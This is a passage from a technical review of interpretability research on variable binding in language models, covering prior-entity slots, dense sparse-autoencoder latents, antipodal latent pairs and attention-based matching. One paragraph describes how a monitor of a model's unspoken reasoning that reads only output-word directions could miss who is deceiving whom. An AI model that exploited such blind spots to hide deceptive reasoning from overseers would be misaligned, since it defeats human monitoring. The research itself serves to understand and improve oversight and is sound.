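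Patching Alice's own tokens from a list in which she is tall into one in which she is funny made the model answer yes to "Is anyone in the list tall?" Patching Bob's tokens, which carry the information that the previous person is tall, had almost no effect.

**What is the tall character's name?** In the second list, Alice and Carol swapped traits but kept their positions. Patching their own tokens changed the name the model gave, but patching the tokens of the people listed after them did not, even though those tokens contain both the name and the trait of the preceding person.

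So the model uses the prior-entity slot to compare neighbours and to find who came next, but not to look up a fact about one person. One likely reason is that the person's own tokens already hold that fact. This would fit the finding in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models collect the relevant facts at the last token once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running summary.

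The effects on the first two questions show that the model uses the prior-entity slot. The negative results apply only to answers that the model gives immediately, because the researchers did not study step-by-step reasoning in writing.

### Two bindings on one token

Some sentences require a model to attach two people to one word. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" is the object of both verbs, and both people come before it. Each prompt followed a sentence like this with a second one, such as "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and the model then completed a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". There were 100 such pairs with four questions about each, for a total of 400 prompts.

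This is the binding problem in a single vector. The same two people and two verbs come before both "food" and "drinks", so a model that added up their features would get the same sum at both words. The grid would not solve the problem if a word's two cells had to share one plane. If Alice and Bob have entity indices 1 and 2, and "prepares" and "consumes" have relation indices 1 and 2, then "food" belongs in [1, 1] and [2, 2], and "drinks" belongs in [2, 1] and [1, 2]. Both pairs add up to [3, 3].

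Two controls express the same facts without the crowding:

- In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
- In the flipped version, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". The model can then store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

Random guessing between the two objects gives 50%. A score of 75% is not a pass either, because a model that stored only one of the two facts at each object would answer half the questions correctly and guess on the other half (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

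Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made errors regularly. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated version and also did much better on the flipped one, so the vocabulary and the question did not cause the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and the stronger model in each family always did better than the weaker one.

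The results count only answers that were one of the two objects, which made up at least 79% of each model's answers. The researchers could test only models whose providers let them write the beginning of the answer. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the test doesn't show the limits of the stronger models released in 2026.

The researchers could not inspect the successful models' activations, so it is unclear how these models handle two entities on one token. They suggest three possibilities. The model could make a single code for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", and put both codes on "food". It could use one slot for Alice and "prepares" and another for Bob and "consumes". Or it could avoid the problem by storing one fact on "food" and the other on the next token, such as the full stop.

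Each person prepares one item and consumes the other, so a model that knows only that Alice consumes drinks could infer that she prepares food. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model holds two bindings on one token. A test in which some people prepare and consume the same thing would block this shortcut.

The failures may matter less in practice than in these tests, because a model that can write out its reasoning could first restate the sentence as two separate facts, which most of these models handle well.

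### One shared code and several codes at once

In the grid, many tokens share one set of directions, and each token's place in the grid shows which entity and relation it belongs to. This works because each attribute belongs to only one entity. The slots instead separate facts about two entities on the same token by giving each entity its own directions.

The grid and the slots could be parts of one system, with a grid inside the current-entity slot, but neither study tested this. Dai and colleagues decoded indices, which show where an attribute belongs, while the slot probes decoded the traits themselves. A natural next step would be to look for the previous entity's index in the prior-entity slot.

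Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Probes could decode both colours at a later mention of the cup. The researchers then trained a subspace of at most four dimensions that controlled which colour the model gave. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a painting, a belief or the past, also controlled the answer in the others, far more than random subspaces did. The main model was the small Qwen2.5-3B, and the pattern held in two other model families. The model kept both values available and used one shared code to choose between them, whereas Qwen3-32B didn't use its prior-entity slot to answer direct questions.

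Information about roles can also be missing from the part of a model that an interpretability tool reads. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied sentences in which one person does something to another, such as a doctor treating a nurse. In three models, linear probes on the whole residual stream could tell who did what almost perfectly. Some researchers have proposed monitoring a model's unspoken reasoning through directions tied to words that the model might output. Probes limited to these directions did worse than probes limited to a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads only those directions could detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who is deceiving whom.

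The slots cause a similar problem for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the words around the tokens that activate it most. If the latent represents a trait of the previous person, those words describe someone else, and the label will probably be wrong.

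## 2024 to 2026: dense dictionary latents that follow the context

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the passages that activate it most. This often fails for dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, because the passages seem to have nothing in common. Experiments from 2025 traced dense latents to the language model's own activations, although many researchers had for some time thought they were flaws in the autoencoder. The experiments also found dense latents in the middle layers that seem to follow whatever a text is about at the moment.

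### Noise or signal

The average density of an SAE's latents is the number of latents active at each token divided by the size of the dictionary. With 100 of 16,384 latents active, the average density is 0.6%, so a latent active on 30% of tokens is a rare exception. With 512 of 2,048 active, the average is 25%, so dense latents are unavoidable.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, included SAEs of this second kind, trained on GPT-2 Small. At 512 active latents, two of the study's quality measures got worse. An automated test for simple explanations rated these latents well on average, but only because a latent that is active almost everywhere is trivial to describe.

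Dense latents also appeared in SAEs with more sensible settings. Gao and colleagues noted a few that recurred in their GPT-2 Small autoencoders. They also noted pairs of latents that pointed in opposite directions, which they attributed to a failure of optimisation.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that a common way of scoring SAEs hides the problem of dense latents, because it averages over latents chosen at random. A hundred latents that are each active on 20% of tokens make up only 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384, but on average 20 of them are active at any token. Members of the team changed the training penalty to remove such latents. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes the change. A reader of that post objected that the latents might be directions of a subspace that the model uses densely. In that case, splitting them into sparser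 latents could raise the interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson write that researchers at Anthropic had often assumed that dense features were noise. They examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate the model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its activations. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Many related to tokenisation or grammar, such as features for commas and newlines. This surprised them because they might have expected a dictionary with 30 million features to split dense features into sparser ones.

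### Removing the dense directions

If the training procedure created dense latents by itself, an SAE should develop them whatever activations it trained on. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that it does not, and Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, also concluded that dense latents capture real signals. The two groups then worked together on the longer study by Sun and colleagues, which ran the test on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, layer 25:

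1. Train an SAE on the layer's residual stream and find its dense latents.
2. Take the subspace that these latents span, and set the part of every activation that lies in it to zero.
3. Train a new SAE on what is left, and measure how dense its latents are.
4. For comparison, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero. The SAEs were trained on a billion tokens of web text, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the comparison SAE.

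So the training procedure produces dense latents only when the activations contain something in a particular subspace. Longer training doesn't remove them, since their number stayed the same after about the first 100,000 steps.

One pair of dense latents lined up with the first principal component, but the others had only a small part of their length in the top five components. Most dense latents therefore probably do more than reconstruct the directions in which activations vary most, which any SAE has to get right to keep its error low.

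The ablation test can't show whether the model uses the dense subspace, because it changes the SAE's input, not the model. There is better evidence that the model uses one pair of dense latents. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction from the residual stream, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell, meaning the predictions became more certain. Removing the directions of randomly chosen latents changed the entropy much less. Their categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

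Individual dense latents are also less reliable than the subspace they span. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random weights find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sparse latents learn particular directions because the wrong ones would require more active latents. Dense latents are often active together anyway, so mixtures of the model's real directions can reconstruct the activations equally well with few extra active latents. If the model has one direction for sentence position and another for paragraph position, an SAE might learn two blends of them.

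In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesize that activations contain a low-dimensional dense component that matters to the model but doesn't suit a sparse dictionary. To test this, they add a small linear channel alongside the SAE to capture that component.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. Many dense latents have a partner with nearly opposite vectors. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give every latent *i* an antipodality score:

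sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ]

Here *e* stands for encoder vectors, *d* for decoder vectors, and cos for cosine similarity, which is −1 when two vectors point in opposite directions. If a latent's similarities to its partner are −0.95 and −0.98, its score is 0.93. Two latents that were almost copies would also score high, but the researchers found that scores near 1 came only from opposite vectors. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also scored high in GPT-2 Small and in JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activation threshold.

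The pairs make sense because latents in these SAEs can't be negative, so a variable that goes up and down around a middle value needs one latent for "above" and another for "below". Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that two are always enough for a single variable, even when a cluster of extreme values might seem to need its own latent.

His proof is about dictionaries trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose a variable has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on five tokens. With one latent, the SAE has to use the lowest value as its baseline, and the activations add up to 16. With two latents, it can use the median, 2, as the baseline, and the activations are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 8, which add up to 12. A third latent for the extreme value wouldn't reduce the sum, because that value adds 8 whichever latent represents it.

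If the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 10 instead, the median is the lowest value, so no values lie below it for a second latent to represent. When the penalty is small, a variable therefore gets one latent if it is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, and two otherwise. Because the split is at the median, neither latent in a pair is active on more than half of the tokens. This agrees with the 10% to 50% range that researchers usually report for dense latents. The proof doesn't strictly cover TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents and have no such penalty.

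Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues also found that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that one latent in such an SAE can represent two opposite concepts, and that these SAEs did better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that these SAEs reconstructed the activations of Pythia-160M less accurately than TopK SAEs, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results.

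A well-optimised SAE with non-negative latents should therefore produce these pairs, although OpenAI's researchers suspected in 2024 that they were a failure of optimisation. The pairs still come from the SAE, which uses separate latents for the two directions of a line along which the model's activations vary on most tokens. Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs among the dense features of their transcoder. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, for words that are unlikely to end a sentence and words that could end one, had a similarity of only −0.14. A transcoder's features describe steps in a computation, so there is no particular reason for them to pair up.

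### Latents whose concept changes with the text

Sun and colleagues found six classes of dense latents in Gemma-2-2B: context-binding latents, and latents that track the position in a sentence, paragraph or text, regulate how certain the predictions are, promote words with a given first letter, respond to content words, or reconstruct the first principal component.

These latents stood out in the middle layers because they stay active over long stretches of text. A latent active on a random 30% of tokens would have runs of about 1.4 tokens on average, but these are active on whole phrases and passages, and position alone doesn't explain the pattern. Within a text, activity in an opposite pair often switches from one latent to the other when the main topic or entity changes.

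In layer 12, for example, latents 7541 and 2009 are a pair. In a text about a casino, 7541 was active on facts about the casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Two other pairs behaved in a similar way:

| Pair | Layer | One text | Another text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7541 / 2009 | 12 | Casino facts / looking for a buyer | Healthcare / a press conference |
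| 14906 / 14599 | 12 | Descriptions of a game / the teams and who won or lost | Words and numbers about sunrise / years and locations |
| 15275 / 11449 | 13 | Children's mental health / the podcast | Promotions at Dave & Buster's, a restaurant chain / financial measures |

Sun and colleagues also asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, to explain latent 7541 from five passages that activated it. When the passages came from a single text, it gave specific explanations, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or the effects of trauma on children. When they came from five different texts, it gave vague ones, such as lists of related items or references to something specific and named. Sun and colleagues point out that this is partly expected, because five passages from one text share a subject regardless of what the latent responds to.

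### The steering experiment

Explanations like these come only from watching when a latent is active. To see what the directions do, Sun and colleagues pushed the model along them and checked whether it wrote about a different topic. For a pair with latents F1 and F2, the experiment goes like this:

1. Give Gemma-2-2B a web text of at least 400 tokens that ends at a line break.
2. Collect the phrases in that text on which F1 was active for at least five tokens in a row, and do the same for F2.
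3. Let the model continue the text without steering. Show the continuation to Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which decides whether it is more like the F1 phrases, more like the F2 phrases, or unclear.
4. Let the model continue the text again, once with steering towards F1 and once towards F2. At the last token, remove whatever the activation contains along the pair's directions, then add the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. Ask the judge again.

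Sometimes the unsteered continuation already resembles the F1 phrases, so steering towards F1 would look successful even if it did nothing. The researchers therefore count flips, cases where the judge's verdict changes after steering. In the casino text, for example, if the unsteered model continues about the casino but writes about the buyer after steering towards 2009, that is a correct flip. The score for a pair is the share of its flips that match the steering direction.

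If steering merely disturbed the text, about half of the flips would be correct, because the researchers steer in both directions. They classify a latent as context-binding if its score is above 75%. The pair of latents 14906 and 14599 scored 76.5%, and the pair 15275 and 11449 scored 81.5%.

These scores measure the share of flipped verdicts that were correct, not how often steering works. A pair that flipped 50 verdicts in 2,000 attempts, 40 of them correctly, would score 80%, the same as a pair that flipped 1,000 and got 800 right. The researchers left out pairs with fewer than 40 flips, which guards against high scores due to chance but still allows pairs that rarely flip a verdict.

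### The judge's unclear verdicts

The judge then compared continuations with phrases from other texts that had activated the same latents. If a latent has a fixed meaning, this should make little difference. A Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responds to the bridge in every text, so a judge could use examples from any text to recognise a continuation about the bridge.

For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, which come from layers 12 to 17, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the phrases came from the same text and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. For the pair 7541 and 2009, the rate rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

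The low rates are less impressive than they look, because each continuation continues the text that supplied the phrases and would probably resemble some of them after almost any kind of steering. Steering along random directions would be a useful comparison. The high rates are the evidence against a fixed meaning, or at least against one that the judge could recognise.

### A register or a general property

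Sun and colleagues suggest that the directions work as registers, which the model uses to track the currently active concept. The text determines what a register holds, as a program determines what a variable holds.

Alternatively, each direction may have one general meaning that is hard to name. For example, 7541 might respond to background information and 2009 to events. In the casino text, the background would be the facts about the casino and the event would be the search for a buyer. In the other text, the background would be healthcare and the event would be the press conference. This is only an illustration, but it fits both texts, and the steering results don't rule it out. Steering towards "background" in the casino text would produce facts about the casino, because the prompt is about a casino. A judge given phrases from the same text would recognise these facts at once, but a judge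 given background information about other subjects might well answer "unclear".

The researchers acknowledge that this reading is hard to rule out. They lean towards registers because the steered continuations mention specific ideas from the text. But the model has just read at least 400 tokens containing those ideas, so it could be taking them from the text while the steering supplies only something general.

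Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by writing many texts with the same two topics, varying which topic comes first and which one is background, and checking which topic latent 7541 follows. If it always followed the background topic, the general reading would be right. If it always followed the topic that came first, both readings would be partly right, because being introduced first is a general property that can also tell two topics apart. The order codes in binding IDs work the same way.

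Sun and colleagues compared the dense subspaces of different layers by the angles between them and found that layers 10 to 22 of Gemma-2-2B share much the same one. Subspaces of randomly chosen sparse latents were nearly perpendicular from layer to layer. The stability of the dense subspace fits the idea of a register, which would have to stay in the same place while several layers read from it and write to it. But the shared subspace also contains the other kinds of dense latent, so the context-binding directions may not be what keeps it stable.

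Dorrell and Deng and colleagues study why dense latents arise, not what they mean in a given text. The steering result still seems to rest on one study, which used one model and one SAE per layer.

### Two senses of "binding"

The word "binding" means different things in "context-binding" latents and binding IDs, although Sun and colleagues cite Feng and Steinhardt's work when they discuss what the latents might do.

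In research on entities and attributes, binding links two things in a text, such as Bob and Thailand, whereas a context-binding latent links a direction in the model to a concept. For the length of one text, latent 7541 is linked to the casino and latent 2009 to the buyer, but these links don't show which attribute belongs to which entity.

Binding IDs and these dense latents are both codes that don't depend on particular words and get their content from the text. But binding IDs help the model answer questions, which researchers have tested by swapping the IDs. Sun and colleagues used ordinary web texts and asked which topic a continuation was about. They did not test whether steering changes which attribute the model assigns to an entity. They say their findings don't prove a binding mechanism and only raise the possibility that dense subspaces play a similar role.

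The latents track the current topic. This makes them more like the current-entity slot in Qwen3-32B, whose content also changes as a text moves on, than like a mark that a person and a country share. A pair of opposite latents covers a single direction, so at each token it can indicate one of two topics and how strongly, which is enough for a text that alternates between them. A single direction could in principle hold more, since Dai and colleagues found seven order indices along one in Llama 2 7B, but switching between two topics is not evidence of such a scale.

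Gur-Arieh and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B, and found binding information at the last token in layers 16 to 18, which overlap with the layers of the context-binding pairs. The overlap means little by itself, because the middle layers do many things. The obvious experiment is to test these latents on lists of entity-attribute pairs. Researchers could give the model "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", reverse the activation of a latent pair such as 7541 and 2009 at "Thailand", and ask where Bob lives. If the answer stayed the same for every context-binding pair, these latents would have little in common with binding IDs beyond the name.

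## Is variable binding inherently non-sparse?

Researchers use "sparse" in several senses, and binding can be sparse in one sense but not another. So although the context-binding latents are dense and seem to track whatever a text is about, sparse dictionaries may still be able to describe binding.

### Four questions in one word

Compare a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge with a code that marks "Thailand" as part of the second pair in a text:

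| Question | Golden Gate Bridge latent | Code for "second pair" |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the direction active? | On very few tokens | Unknown in ordinary text |
| How many directions does a token need? | One | Two or three for order in some attention heads, about 50 for the whole binding subspace of one model |
| Does the direction have one fixed meaning? | Yes | "Second" stays the same, but what is second changes with every text |
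| What does the model do with it? | Can add it to other evidence for an answer | Multiplies it with a code at another token to see if they match |

How often a latent is active doesn't determine whether it can be interpreted on its own. A latent for commas is active on many tokens but always means the same thing. An order code could be active on very few tokens, and one still couldn't interpret it without knowing which other token carries the same code.

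SAE training controls how many latents are active at a time, and therefore how often they are active on average. It doesn't require a latent to have one meaning, and it doesn't depend on what later layers do with the latent. So an SAE could find every binding code without explaining how the model matches them.

### Counting latents

With 1,000 names and 1,000 places, a dictionary with one latent for every pair, such as "Bob lives in Thailand", needs 1,000,000 latents. A dictionary with one latent for each name, each place and each of 20 order codes needs 2,020.

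The pair latents would also be hard to learn. If one token in a thousand is a place bound to a name, a billion tokens of training text contain a million examples, or about one per pair if all pairs are equally common. Each place latent would get about 1,000 examples and each order latent about 50,000. A dictionary of pairs would have no latent for a pair that never appeared in the training text.

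The training objective can still push an SAE towards learning latents for pairs, because it penalises active latents but not the size of the dictionary. At "Thailand", the small dictionary has two active latents, "Thailand" and "second", while the big one has only "Bob lives in Thailand". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" to avoid using "red" and "triangle" together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines the same incentive in a model with two hidden dimensions.

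Counting is therefore a good argument against a dictionary of pairs, but not against sparse dictionaries in general, since two active latents out of 2,020 is very sparse. Whether a sparse dictionary works depends on whether the model itself keeps the parts separate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) works out what a dictionary would find under two ways of combining a pair (*x*, *y*) into one vector, where *x* and *y* are each sums of a few out of *m* feature vectors.

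One way is to transform each member with its own matrix and add the results:

r = Ax + By

If the matrices *A* and *B* are random, a feature *v* has the direction *Av* when it belongs to *x* and a nearly unrelated direction, *Bv*, when it belongs to *y*. For *m* concepts, a dictionary would therefore find 2*m* directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. The slots in Qwen3-32B look like an example, because "tall" has one direction for the current person and a nearly independent one for the previous person. With 15 traits and two slots, a dictionary would need only 30 latents.

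The other way is to multiply the two vectors into Smolensky's grid and squash the grid back to the original length with a projection π. If *x* = Σ aᵢvᵢ and *y* = Σ bⱼvⱼ, then

r = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

Now every combination of features has its own direction, so a thousand features can become a million. The model itself creates these directions, so no choice of training objective would avoid them. Many of the combinations would be too rare for an SAE to find. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that a dictionary systematically misses in this way. They also see a hopeful side, since a method that could factor the combinations into their parts would make a dictionary much shorter.

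Echo features could also complicate attempts to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example in which toxicity has one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. A probe could predict toxicity well from the previous-word direction alone, but removing that direction might do little to stop the model from writing toxic text if it relies mostly on the current word. They suggest this could help explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour often isn't the best one for changing it.

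### Bindings in a single vector

Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs are additive. Multiplication seems to matter more when a model has to fit a whole scene into one vector, as dual encoders do. These have one network for images and one for captions. Each network outputs a single vector, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well the image and caption match. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. Given an image of a red car beside a blue dog, these models often can't tell the right caption from one with the colours swapped.

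The failure is not a matter of too little space. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved that vectors with as few as 2*k* numbers can distinguish scenes of *k* objects. A factored code can do it cheaply at realistic sizes. Such a code builds the vector for a pair from one vector for the object and one for the attribute. For example, let the vectors consist of 1s and −1s, and let the model multiply them position by position:

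| | Vector | × car (1, −1, 1, −1) | × dog (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| **blue** | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The vectors for the red car and the blue dog add up to (2, 0, 0, −2), and those for the blue car and the red dog add up to (2, 0, 0, 2), so four numbers are enough to distinguish the two scenes.

This code is compact for the model, which stores only one vector per word. A dictionary needs many more features to represent it, because every combination has a different direction. So a network's compact representation of binding may not have a compact description as a sparse list of features.

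The code also gets harder to read as scenes grow. If the *k* pair vectors in a scene are perpendicular and their sum is scaled to length 1, swapping two attributes changes two of the *k* vectors, so the correct caption scores 2/*k* higher than the swapped one. The gap is 1 with two objects and 0.2 with ten. For phrases nested inside phrases, with *b* parts at each of *D* levels, Lo's idealised gap is 2/*b*ᴰ. With 512-dimensional vectors, as in CLIP, and two parts per level, only two levels could be reliably resolved in Lo's simulations. This limit applies to codes that bind and add at every level, not to every encoder.

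Lo traces the failures of real models mainly to their codes and their training. In training, a model compares the right caption with a wrong one, and a model that ignores which attribute goes with which object does worse only when the wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. If that happens once in 10,000 comparisons, binding lowers the average loss by at most about 0.00007, plus a tiny term. Guessing blindly between two captions gives a loss of 0.69.

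Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately a sum of vectors for its objects, which explains why probes can recover the objects from an image vector. But CLIP's rule for combining "red" and "car" into the vector for a red car is complicated, which probably stops the image and caption networks from learning a shared rule that works for new combinations. Transformers the researchers trained from scratch learned a simple rule, based on multiplying concepts, and handled new combinations once the training data covered enough combinations.

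Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information probes could recover from the summary token of DINOv2-Large. Some of what they recovered was available just from knowing which colours and shapes were present. After subtracting that part, a linear probe recovered 0.8% of the remaining binding information and a quadratic probe recovered 37.9%. A latent's encoder has the same form as a linear probe, a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so a single latent on this token is unlikely to reliably indicate a green square in a crowded scene.

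Most of the information that the quadratic probe found also has the factored structure of the toy code, a product of a colour part and a shape part. Huang and colleagues tried a version of the probe with one set of weights per colour and one per shape, so that "red square" and "red circle" shared the weights for red. With a sixth of the parameters, it recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for the full quadratic probe. Language models mostly keep entities on separate tokens, so binding in them depends more on attention.

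### Matching as multiplication

Attention matches two tokens by a dot product of a query and a key. Leaving out rotary position embeddings, the score between the token that is looking, with vector *x_q*, and the token it might look at, with vector *x_k*, is

s = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k

This is a bilinear form, like the matrix *H* that Feng and colleagues estimated. Now replace each vector with its SAE reconstruction, *x_q* ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ and *x_k* ≈ Σ bⱼdⱼ, where *a* and *b* are the activations of the latents and *d* their directions:

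s ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Gᵢⱼ, with Gᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dⱼ

Each entry of the table *G* measures how strongly latent *i* at one token attracts attention to latent *j* at another. The entries depend on the head's weights and the latents' directions, not on the text.

Take a question about Bob, whose answer is the country in the second pair. Suppose the latents "country" and "second" are active at the last token, "country" and "first" at "France", and "country" and "second" at "Thailand", all with strength 1. Here are two heads with made-up tables:

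| | country–country | same order | different order | Score at France | Score at Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Head 2** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Head 1 gives Thailand 95% of its attention and head 2 gives France 95%, but the active latents are identical in the two cases. A list of the active latents therefore includes the inputs to the match but doesn't show which country the head attends to.

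The match is still sparse and can be understood. Each score in the example has four terms, at most two of which are nonzero. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, *G* has about 268 million entries for every head, but only the entries for active latents matter at a given pair of tokens. Explaining the match therefore takes only the list of active latents and their entries in *G*.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built at Anthropic that explains why an attention head attends where it does. The company's earlier method drew graphs of how features in a model cause one another, but it took each head's attention as given. For a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and then breaks off after a second "Aunt", the old graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

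The new method lists the largest terms of the double sum. For the heads that fetched the name, important terms involved a feature at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers reduced this feature only in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names instead. "Sally" had acquired the feature from the preceding "Aunt", through heads that attend from a first name to a title just before it. The feature is similar to the address in a lookback, and in this case it did appear in a dictionary.

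An attention score can be the sum of several independent terms. For example, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the query's "Mary" feature matched a feature for "the token after Mary", and the feature for names of aunts and uncles matched itself. Pairings between the two kinds of feature contributed little. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the right option drew the attention, and the researchers changed the answer by moving that feature to another option.

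Kamath and colleagues name entity binding as something they would like to study next, so these cases are the nearest they come to it. The method also has gaps that matter for binding:

- It explains the score for one token, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the others, so a full explanation has to say why the wrong country lost.
- Rotary embeddings bring in information about position that isn't in the residual stream.
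- Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct goes into an error term with no label. In the multiple-choice case, such errors kept the researchers from tracing how the "correct answer" feature arose.

If an SAE doesn't learn a binding code, that code would end up in the SAE's error term, and the list of feature pairs would be missing the term that determines the answer.

Related methods use the table differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the scores for every pair of latents from the weights alone, which shows which latents attend mainly to a few others. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the weighted sum over feature pairs into readable rules. HeadVis, a tool presented in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, shows feature attributions alongside other views of an attention head.

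Lee and colleagues found the order and lexical signals inside single heads of Llama-3.1-8B without using dictionaries. Because they had only a few directions, they could split a head's score at each token into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder. In one example, the lexical part was larger than the order part, which somewhat favoured a wrong box, and some of the score remained unexplained. They had to specify in advance what "matching order" meant, whereas an SAE would have to discover it. In their toy model, the method also failed when a head had too few dimensions and stored two variables in overlapping directions.

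### Codes that don't suit an SAE

The binding code itself might not appear as a tidy latent for several reasons, and Wattenberg and Viégas raise one that applies to IDs in particular. An ID only has to match its partner and differ from the other IDs in the same text. A model could therefore use practically random vectors, new ones for each passage, leaving no recurring direction for a dictionary to learn.

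The 2023 mean interventions are evidence against this worry, at least for templated texts. If the IDs had been random in each passage, their differences would have averaged out and the swaps would have failed. The swaps worked, so the IDs evidently recur across passages, which fits the later finding that they largely encode order.

But an order code can produce dense latents if it lies along a single line. A standard latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold. Suppose seven groups have the codes 0 to 6 along a line. One threshold can separate the last group from the rest, or the last three from the first four, but it cannot pick out the fourth group alone. An SAE would need latents for "after the first", "after the second" and so on, which together would identify the group. If the seven groups were equally common, the "after the first" latent would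 be active on 86% of the tokens that carry a code. That latent would be dense and have a vague description, even though the groups themselves are distinct.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that an SAE's design determines what it can find. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a threshold can separate concepts, while TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and all need about the same number of directions. Points on a line through the origin would also violate the assumption about angles, since those on the same side differ only in length. If the codes followed an arc, each point would lie farthest along some direction, and one threshold could isolate it. Order takes up two or three directions in the heads that Lee and colleagues studied, so an arc is possible.

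Codes that use several directions aren't unusual. Wattenberg and Viégas cite Joshua Engels and colleagues, who described features that occupy a surface or curve in activation space. Days of the week arranged in a circle would be an example, because reading off the day requires both coordinates. Engels and colleagues also found that a model can overlay several such shapes using suitable linear transformations, which Wattenberg and Viégas take as a sign that networks could learn something like additive binding. A dictionary represents a feature of this kind as a handful of latents that make sense only together.

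The strength of a latent's activation can also encode the relation. *Order by Scale* describes a small attention-only transformer that represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum, roughly *αx* + *βy*, where the relative sizes of *α* and *β* encode which item came first. The same two latents would then be active for both orders.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on such a model. In one SAE, the activation of a single latent had a correlation of 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004. Scaling the one latent swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of those where it was active. The SAE encoded the order of the inputs in how strongly this latent activated, so a record of only which latents were active would miss it.

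An SAE also processes each token's activation separately. *Priors in Time* argues that standard SAEs implicitly treat the concepts at different tokens as independent, although language model activations depend heavily on context. A binding ID is an extreme case because it is useful only in relation to its counterpart elsewhere in the text. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors, where some relations might appear as separate features.

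### Reasons to expect sparse codes

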